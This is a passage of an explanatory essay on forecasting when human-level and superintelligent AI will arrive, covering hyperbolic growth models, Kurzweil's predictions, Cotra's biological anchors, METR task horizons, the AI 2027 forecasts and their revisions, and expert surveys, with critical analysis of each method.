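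In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L hardware had passed Moravec's estimate, but that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough. He had made a "wild guess" that by 2012 people would know enough neuroscience to write the software for human-level AI. In 2008 he added that he gave superintelligence less than a 50 percent chance by 2033, and that his paper had only outlined the case for expecting it by then.

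Computing power did matter, though. Moravec pointed out that from 1960 to 1990 most AI programs ran on machines that did about a million instructions a second, which he considered barely enough for an insect. He expected programs that learned from examples to improve with more power, and they did. His threshold marked the point at which a suitable program could run, but nobody had such a program yet. Finding one by training takes far more computing than running it, so later forecasters, such as the researcher Ajeya Cotra, estimated the computing needed for training.

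### Curves that reach infinity

An exponential curve and Kurzweil's double exponential both get steeper for ever but are finite on every date. He acknowledges that his Singularity is not a mathematical one, and that growth would merely look infinite to people who could not keep up. Hyperbolic growth, by contrast, reaches infinity on a definite date.

It occurs when a quantity x grows in proportion to its own square:

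dx/dt = k·x².

Dividing both sides by x² and integrating from a starting value x₀ gives:

1/x = 1/x₀ − k·t, so x = 1 / (k·(T − t)), where T = 1/(k·x₀).

As t approaches T, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and x goes to infinity. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 40 years, the next takes 20 and the one after that 10, so infinitely many doublings fit into 80 years.

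In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot applied this idea to the human population in the journal *Science*. In most species, crowding slows growth. They suggested that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. They fitted a slightly more general curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ:

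N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

It typically missed the data by only about 7 percent. The population became infinite at 2026.87, which falls on 13 November 2026.

The exact day was partly a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported at the time that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. The subtitle of von Foerster's paper made the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years, and its last section discussed how people might keep the population steady. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, thinks this possibility of control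 was what interested von Foerster.

The curve worked for about thirty years. For 1990 it gives 5.0 billion people, slightly fewer than the actual 5.3 billion. "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", a 1987 follow-up in *Science*, appears in a list kept by the cybernetician Stuart Umpleby. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the curve's accuracy began to falter around 1993. It then quickly overshot, giving 10.9 billion for 2010, when there were about 7 billion people, and 96 billion for the start of 2025, when there were about 8.2 billion. The actual annual growth rate had peaked at just over 2 percent in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 percent. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026).

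Von Foerster's group had good reasons to trust their curve. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the population estimates available to him, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko recently fitted a hyperbola to the period of fast growth that began around 1700 and got 2030, only a few years from the original date. The pattern was real, but the margin of five and a half years covered only errors in fitting the curve, not the possibility that growth would stop following it. Growth did stop following it, which Cohen attributes to people choosing to have fewer children.

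The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff applied similar reasoning to AI in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985). While people do the research, computers improve at a rate set by the size and skill of the human research community. Once machines do it, their rate of improvement depends on their own ability. If their percentage growth per year is proportional to that ability, their growth follows the equation above. Solomonoff called the date on which it diverges the "infinity point". This gives Good's intelligence explosion a definite mathematical form, but the divergence depends on the squared term. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, the exponent may fall to 1, which gives ordinary exponential growth, or below 1, which gives slower growth.

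All these curves are deterministic, meaning that the starting value fixes every later value. In 2020 David Roodman, an economist at Open Philanthropy, replaced the curve with a random process in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. He used estimates of world economic output back to 10,000 BCE. In his model, output tends to grow faster as it gets larger, but random shocks push it up or down at every moment, so each run of the model produces a different possible history.

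A shock to output shifts the date of the explosion more if it happens earlier, because under hyperbolic growth the time remaining is inversely proportional to output. If a lucky decade makes output 10 percent larger than expected with 1,000 years to go, the explosion comes about 91 years sooner. With 20 years to go, the same shock brings it forward by less than two years. Roodman therefore got a spread of dates, with a median of 2047. In almost every run of the model, output eventually reached infinity.

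Roodman did not expect infinite output either, and took the result as a sign that his model leaves out something important, such as limited natural resources. He also noted that the model fits poorly with two centuries of steady growth in income per person in the richest countries. Adding randomness gives a range of dates that better reflects the uncertainty if growth keeps following the same law, but it does not help with von Foerster's problem, because every simulated history still assumes that the law holds.

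### Kurzweil's gas analogy

In reply to the objection that nobody can predict inventions, Kurzweil (2006) agrees that single projects are unpredictable, but says he can forecast the cost of computing or of reading DNA years ahead. He compares technology to a gas, in which nobody can predict the path of one molecule but the laws of thermodynamics describe the behaviour of trillions very precisely. Kurzweil (2007) gives the falling price of the transistor as an example. Thousands of companies in dozens of countries brought the price down through wars and recessions, yet on a graph it looks like the output of a laboratory experiment.

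The argument does not require a deterministic universe. Kurzweil describes the molecules as moving at random, and the average would be just as steady if their motion were truly random. The argument relies on the same statistics as the forecast for radioactive atoms.

Averages become steady only if the parts are largely independent. Suppose that 10,000 companies each make progress that varies by 50 percent from year to year. If they are independent, their average varies by 50 percent divided by √10,000, or 0.5 percent. If some of the same events affect them all, so that the correlation between any two is 0.1, the average varies by about 50 percent × √0.1, or 16 percent, and adding more companies hardly reduces it.

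Technology companies are not very independent of one another, because they compete for the same investors, buy from the same suppliers and copy one another's successes. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print almost all of the most advanced chips. Chip companies also planned for years around the pace set by Moore's law, so some of the smoothness that impressed Kurzweil may have come from coordination. These ties could make a trend very regular while it lasts, but they would also allow the whole industry to slow down at once.

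Population growth is an even closer test of the analogy. Billions of people decide whether to have children, mostly without coordinating with other families, and the total followed a smooth curve for centuries. It left the curve because education, contraception and city life, which have no equivalent in a gas, led people in many countries to have fewer children. The regularity of a gas also follows from well-tested physical laws, whereas Kurzweil inferred his law from the trends he wanted to extend.

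The physicist Theodore Modis, whose list of historical milestones Kurzweil had used in one of his graphs, made a different objection in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He argued that growth in nature follows an S-curve, which looks exponential only at the start. The usual equation for such a curve is:

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K),

where K is the ceiling. When x is 1 percent of K, it grows at 99 percent of the full exponential rate, a difference too small to notice in most historical data. A curve with a ceiling of 100 and one with a ceiling of 10,000 look almost the same until x reaches 1. At that point the first has fewer than seven doublings left and the second about thirteen.

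Kurzweil had already replied in the 2001 essay that each technology does follow an S-curve, but a new one takes over before the old one levels off. Computing had moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and overall growth had continued. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to follow.

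History gives some support to the idea that a new technology will take over when an old one reaches its limits. Moravec describes how experienced engineers warned in the mid-1970s that chips were close to their limits, and how progress then sped up because research laboratories already had solutions when the industry needed them. But four successful replacements do not guarantee a fifth, and nanotubes have not replaced silicon. Chip companies have kept improving silicon and have gained a lot from parallel computation, though with longer doubling times than Kurzweil expected. Modis was right that we cannot infer a ceiling from early growth, but this also means he could not establish that the ceiling was near.

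Nobody in this dispute thinks exponential growth can continue forever. Bostrom points out that even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light would gain resources only in proportion to the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually overtakes cubic growth. Kurzweil agrees that there are physical limits but thinks they will not matter this century.

### How Kurzweil's predictions have fared

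*The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009. He rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. He counted the first two groups as correct, which gave him a score of 86 percent.

Outside judges were less generous. Stuart Armstrong, who had also analysed the database of 95 AI timelines, divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them from true to false. Their ratings split roughly evenly between right and wrong, which Armstrong thought was good for predictions made ten years ahead. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019, and the volunteers rated more than half of the statements as plainly false.

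Much of the gap between 86 percent and about half comes from how the judges treated vague or compound claims. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computers would "disappear", that glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina, and that people would have very fast wireless connections everywhere. The first two predictions were wrong. The third was partly right, because many people in rich countries had mobile internet by then, but it was not very fast or available everywhere. A judge might score the whole passage as partly correct, or score each claim separately and record two failures.

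Neither set of scores measures how much skill was involved, since a list with many easy predictions can score well without much foresight. Kurzweil did not give probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score, and nobody asked how many of the statements a cautious person would have got right in 1999.

Many of the failed predictions were about products and habits, and Kurzweil says the gas analogy covers only broad measures such as the price of computing, so some of the criticism doesn't apply to his curves. But this limit also weakens his most famous forecast, because "everything that any human being can do" describes ability, and a graph of prices doesn't show when a machine will have it.

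Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI looks much more plausible than it did in 1999, when many AI researchers considered it far too early. Machines can now do a large share of the writing, programming and mathematics that people do, and some forecasters expect human-level AI before 2029. Kurzweil also has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass a Turing test by then. The rules give each judge two hours with each candidate, much longer than the five-minute tests in which GPT-4.5 did well. His forecast that machines will do everything people can is harder to satisfy, because it includes physical work such as nursing patients and repairing roofs.

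If the date turns out to be right, the reasoning behind it will have been only partly right. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy a brain's worth of computing several years before then, which probably won't happen. He thought the most compelling route to the software was to scan the brain and copy its design, but today's systems came mainly from training neural networks on huge amounts of text. His 2001 essay did mention that route too, and predicted that computers would learn to read on their own in the 2010s and could then read all the world's literature.

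## Forecasts by models of computing power, task length and automated research

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil estimated how much computing it takes to run a mind. More recent forecasters have estimated how much it takes to train one, how long a task an AI can complete, and how much AI already speeds up the research that improves it. They put these estimates into models that assign probabilities to a range of dates.

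### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known early model of this kind. She tried to estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take, using the methods of 2020, to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew the number, so she spread her probability over several guesses based on biology. The lowest, about 10²⁴, was the brain's speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second multiplied by the roughly 10⁹ seconds a person takes to grow up. The highest, about 10⁴¹, was a rough total of the operations performed by every nervous system in evolutionary history. She put most of the probability between these two.

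Cotra then projected how much training a developer could afford each year as chips got cheaper, budgets grew and better algorithms reduced the computing needed. For each year, the chance that someone could train transformative AI was the share of her distribution that lay below the affordable amount. That chance reached one half in about 2050. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040. A reader quoted in *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a collection of comments on her model, points out that she attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion rather than to events in the world.

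Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was much too low. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years, but the research group Epoch AI later estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models. A thousandfold saving requires ten halvings, which would take about 25 years at Cotra's rate and less than seven at Epoch's.

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, objected to forecasting AI's arrival from the amount of computation the brain performs. He argued that the brain is one particular design, and that an AI would use its resources so differently that the brain's figure cannot constrain the date. He pointed out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, the computing needed depends on how well people understand minds, so they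 might succeed with far less than the brain uses or fail with far more.

Cotra's range covered 17 orders of magnitude, which is so wide that biology hardly constrained her forecast. The forecast depended heavily on her projections of prices, budgets and algorithms. Yudkowsky's objection removes a reason to believe in 2050 but does not support another date, although he expected AI sooner.

### Task time horizons

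In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced a measure of AI ability based on how long tasks take people. Its researchers time skilled people on software and research tasks, have an AI attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve to show how the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The AI's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. METR also reports a stricter 80 percent horizon. Both are measured in human working time, so an AI with a three-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person three hours.

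METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but the doubling then sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's 2026 revision of the test, gives a recent figure of 3.5 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate. The acceleration was probably not limited to METR's tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines and accelerating curves to four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, systems trained to work through a problem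 before answering.

*METR Time Horizons* predicts that the faster pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers can't keep rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning once it takes up a large share of their computing budgets. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

To turn the measure into a forecast, someone has to choose a threshold. In May 2026 METR reported an 80 percent horizon of 3.1 hours. If the threshold is a working year of 2,000 hours, the horizon has to double:

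log₂(2,000 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 9.3 times.

At four months per doubling this takes 37 months, until mid-2029. At seven months it takes 65 months, until late 2031.

The date is earlier if the doublings speed up. One reason to expect this is that a person who can run a one-year project already has most of the skills needed for a two-year one. Kwa accepts a version of this argument in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, reasoning that a true AGI could do tasks of any length, so the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last, the AI can do tasks that take a working year after 25 months, in mid-2028. If each takes 20 percent less, it gets there in the autumn of 2027.

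Like von Foerster's population, such a curve reaches infinity on a definite date. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, this happens after 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months. The AI's present ability has little effect on the forecast. If the horizon in May 2026 had been 3.1 minutes instead of 3.1 hours, the AI would reach a horizon of one working year after 32 months, only seven months later. On the ordinary exponential curve, the same change would delay it by almost two years.

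Kwa mainly criticizes the timelines model behind recent forecasts for being highly sensitive to how fast the doubling time shrinks, since there is little data on this. He also doubts that long horizons have a clear meaning. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to do a person's job without help, or it might need as much feedback from a manager as the person would.

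The test also lacks tasks long enough to measure some models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used another benchmark to estimate a 50 percent horizon of about 40 hours for Anthropic's model Mythos, but the longest task in METR's collection was 30 hours.

### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) forecast the arrival of superintelligence in a detailed story. They wrote it one period at a time, threw out the first complete version and started again. They drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. The company then builds the largest data centres in the world to train a model using 4 × 10²⁷ operations, 200 times as many as GPT-4 needed. During 2027 its AIs take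 over all of its coding, then its research, and become superintelligent. The story has two endings, one where developers slow down and one where they keep racing.

Many readers took the title as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their medians were somewhat later. If, say, 2027 has a 20 percent chance, 2028 and 2029 have 15 percent each, and the rest is spread over later decades, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is the end of 2029, when the total reaches 50 percent.

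The group behind the scenario, the AI Futures Project, published a mathematical model in December 2025. It forecasts a series of milestones:

- Automated Coder: a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This comes close to superintelligence, which would have to exceed them greatly.

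In the model, AI improves through bigger training runs and better software. How fast the software improves depends on how much code people and AIs can write, how much computing power is available for experiments, and "research taste", the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments. As AIs improve, they write more of the code and choose better experiments, so the software improves faster and the next AIs are better still. The model thus divides Good's intelligence explosion into parts that someone could try to measure.

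As in Solomonoff's equation, whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose AIs do all the research, computing power stays fixed, and doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the rate of research. Progress then accelerates only if each doubling of the total research to date yields more than one doubling of efficiency. Researchers have to estimate this yield from noisy data.

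### The revisions of April and August 2026

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought their forecasts forward in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the forecaster Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had adopted METR's revised test, added results from three new models, and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

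Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the 80 percent horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change alone removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂3), or six months at his doubling time. The threshold still depended partly on individual judgement, as in the forecasts of the 1960s.

By August they had become less happy with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two more ways to estimate its arrival, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They preferred uplift, and gave a simple version of the calculation. It assumes that uplift minus one, the extra work due to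 AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was already 2, that the extra work doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra work must then grow from 1 to 19:

log₂19 ≈ 4.2 doublings × 5 months ≈ 21 months, or May 2028.

The starting value is hard to measure. An earlier METR experiment found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 in an internal survey. A starting value of 1.04 puts the Automated Coder in 2030, and a value of 4 puts it in September 2027.

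Surveys of this kind are weak evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question the staff answered and how long they spent on it. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Lifland and colleagues accept that staff probably overestimate uplift, but argue that a constant bias would have little effect on the growth rate.

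The three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder was now November 2027, and he gave an 80 percent chance that it would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, and his 80 percent range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. These forecasts assumed companies would go as fast as technically feasible.

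### METR's report and the November revision

The main evidence for the next revision came from inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an eleven-week study by a small METR team of whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, computing and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. They were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI.

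METR's measurement used an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3.

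Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. (Eighty percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) They point out this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power. In August even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November.

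All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo's earlier forecast had given only an even chance of one before 2029. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. They had tried several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
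| Extending staff's own estimates of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple feedback model by the researcher Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, matched to the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of these methods depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data. The last method is also weak because it relies on selected runs. Lifland and colleagues ran the model with many parameter values and kept only the runs that matched the speed-up. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4 percent of the runs had produced one that large, so the forecast came from unusual runs of a model that had made the observed speed-up look unlikely. The forecast shifted to a later date when they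 also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. They looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

### How AI 2027 has tracked events

The scenario contained many numbers, so Lifland and Kokotajlo could compare their forecasts with what happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the quantities forecast for 2025 were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. In the scenario, the transition from full automation of coding to superintelligence takes place during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

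Even this simple grade depended on how they averaged the predictions. Grouping them by category gave 58 to 66 percent, while averaging them individually gave 75 percent. With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall figure to about 75 percent in July, and the August update gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. In November the same group calculated that AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Progress could therefore be ahead of the scenario on the measure that matters most for an intelligence explosion, even while it is behind on most others. The forecasters graded their own predictions in every case, though they published their method.

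Some early critics have changed their minds. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked forecasters for justifying very short timelines with straight lines on graphs, but now carries a 2026 note that reads "It looks like I was wrong!" Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that progress had been faster than even the figures he published in March 2025 for a continuation of existing trends.

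### Objections to the November forecast

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) is more doubtful about METR's findings, which he had largely endorsed. He argues that they concern the automation of AI research and do not show that automated researchers would soon produce an AI that beats experts in every other field. Producing one might require data from outside AI research that is slow to collect, as many people with long timelines already thought. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains some of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training, but a company can also speed up research by letting its researchers run more experiments.

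In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Davidson takes the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. A twofold speed-up without a severe shortage of computing power counts against the view that such shortages would stop that acceleration early, though they could still stop it later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, in which case better researchers could not make up for a lack of chips.

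In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) disputes the measurements themselves. He compared task horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on their own research work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times as long as either company's figure. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that real research is messier.

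A constant 33-fold gap would shift the forecast date by only about 20 months, or five doublings at four months each. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If he is right, the extrapolations also use the wrong doubling time, and their error grows every month. His case is uncertain because he had little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, and because companies' internal tasks may include some that nobody could complete.

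The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the revision goes in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. METR's report had surprised him less than it surprised many who changed their forecasts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up, whereas the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year.

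### What the models assume about predictability

None of these models requires the universe to be deterministic. In the AI Futures Model, the equations determine the result of each run once the parameters are chosen, but forecasters run it many times because they do not know which values are right. Their probabilities, like Laplace's for the urns, reflect partial knowledge. If progress also depends on truly random events, they have a reason to widen the range of dates, as Roodman did for economic growth.

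The models assume that some trends will continue and that the feedback between AI and research will roughly follow their equations. Both assumptions can fail even in a deterministic world. Someone who extended METR's seven-month doubling time from early 2024 would have missed the effect of reasoning models, whether or not the laws of physics had already determined that those models would be invented.

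People should change their forecasts when they learn something, so frequent revisions do not by themselves show that a forecaster is bad. The group has revised in both directions, moving its dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. But good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because any change they can predict should already be in the forecast. Three moves in the same direction within a year suggest that the group may have been reacting too slowly, though the evidence could also have happened to point the same way each time.

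The failure in November is more serious than a change of a year or two in the median. Lifland's range for Automated Coder covered more than four decades, so a moderate change was likely. The forecast of the speed-up due to AI was for less than three months ahead, and the most aggressive version of the model gave the eventual estimate a probability under 4 percent. If METR's estimate is right, a forecast of 4 percent gets a Brier score of (0.04 − 1)² = 0.92, where the worst possible score is 1. If the true speed-up was nearer 1.2, the model did well and the forecasters overreacted. The forecasters had found the agreement between three methods encouraging, but within three months they learned that all three could be wrong together.

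Mowshowitz notes that small errors in a feedback model can also produce large errors in the forecast date, because they affect how fast progress accelerates. Still, forecasters have predicted technical trends better than the decisions around them. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then become agents, and he put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Most of his predictions about politics and culture were wrong.

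## Forecasts by surveys and expert panels

The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend on the judgement of a few people. Surveys collect forecasts from many more, in the hope that individual errors will partly cancel out. Early surveys were too small for this to work well. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) lists several, including a 2009 poll of 21 people at a conference on AGI and a 2011 poll of 35 people at another. The median respondent in the 2011 poll gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2050.

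AI Impacts runs the largest series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. In 2023 it wrote to every researcher it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022, and offered them $50 to take part. According to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 people, or 15 percent, replied. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that this is a normal rate for such a large mailing. The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, so people worried about AI had little reason to reply more often than others. Grace still regards the forecasts as "rough estimates".

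### From opinions to a date

The best-known result of the 2023 survey is an even chance of HLMI by 2047. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, calculated that year from the respondents' answers, so no respondent had to name it. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and the other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

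The researchers then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This produced a smooth curve, Fᵢ(t), for the chance that person i would give to HLMI by year t. They averaged the curves of all n people, year by year:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) ÷ n.

The forecast date is the year when F(t) reaches 0.5. For the 1,714 people who answered this question, that was 2047.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tested how much each step of the analysis matters. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through three points. For one respondent who gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. Replacing the gamma curves with flexible ones that matched every answer exactly barely changed the combined forecast.

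Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean makes a larger difference. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 5, 10 and 90 percent. The mean is 35 percent and the median is 10. If their figures for 2100 are 30, 95 and 100 percent, the mean is 75 percent and the median is 95. The median therefore gives lower chances for early dates and higher chances for late ones. Adamczewski prefers it for convenience, but has very little confidence that it is better. Averaging the years themselves doesn't work, because a few people give enormous numbers. When the survey asked how long it would take to have an even chance of automating every occupation, the mean answer was about 784,000 years.

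The forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. People who gave years for fixed probabilities reached an even chance of HLMI after 17 years, compared with 34 years for those who gave probabilities for fixed years. The raw answers show a similar gap, with medians of 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts divided people at random, so the gap is very unlikely to reflect a real difference of opinion between the two groups. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight, and their date of 2047 is a compromise between about 2040 and 2057.

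### Tasks and occupations

The gap is even larger between the answers to two questions that seem nearly equivalent. The survey defines HLMI as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption. Since occupations consist of tasks, full automation should come no later than HLMI, but the 774 people who answered the occupation question put it 69 years later, in 2116.

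Adamczewski's rerun of the original method gives 2110 instead of 2116. He also combined the answers to both questions into a single forecast, using medians and flexible curves:

| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

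Combining the questions thus moves the headline date by 26 years, to 2073, using the same answers. This avoids choosing between the questions, but 2073 is not obviously a better estimate of anyone's belief. A single date also hides strong disagreement, since a quarter of respondents on the combined question gave automation by 2048 less than a 1 percent chance, while another quarter gave it more than 60 percent.

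Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations for the gap. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who answered the occupation question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Some may also have counted physical work only when thinking about occupations, or ignored the instruction to consider feasibility instead of adoption.

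These explanations help account for the gap, but they also suggest that many researchers have no settled date in mind. They probably work out an answer when asked, using whatever the question makes them think of. A larger sample would reduce random error, as more independent companies would in Kurzweil's gas analogy, but it would not remove any error that the question's wording causes in all respondents.

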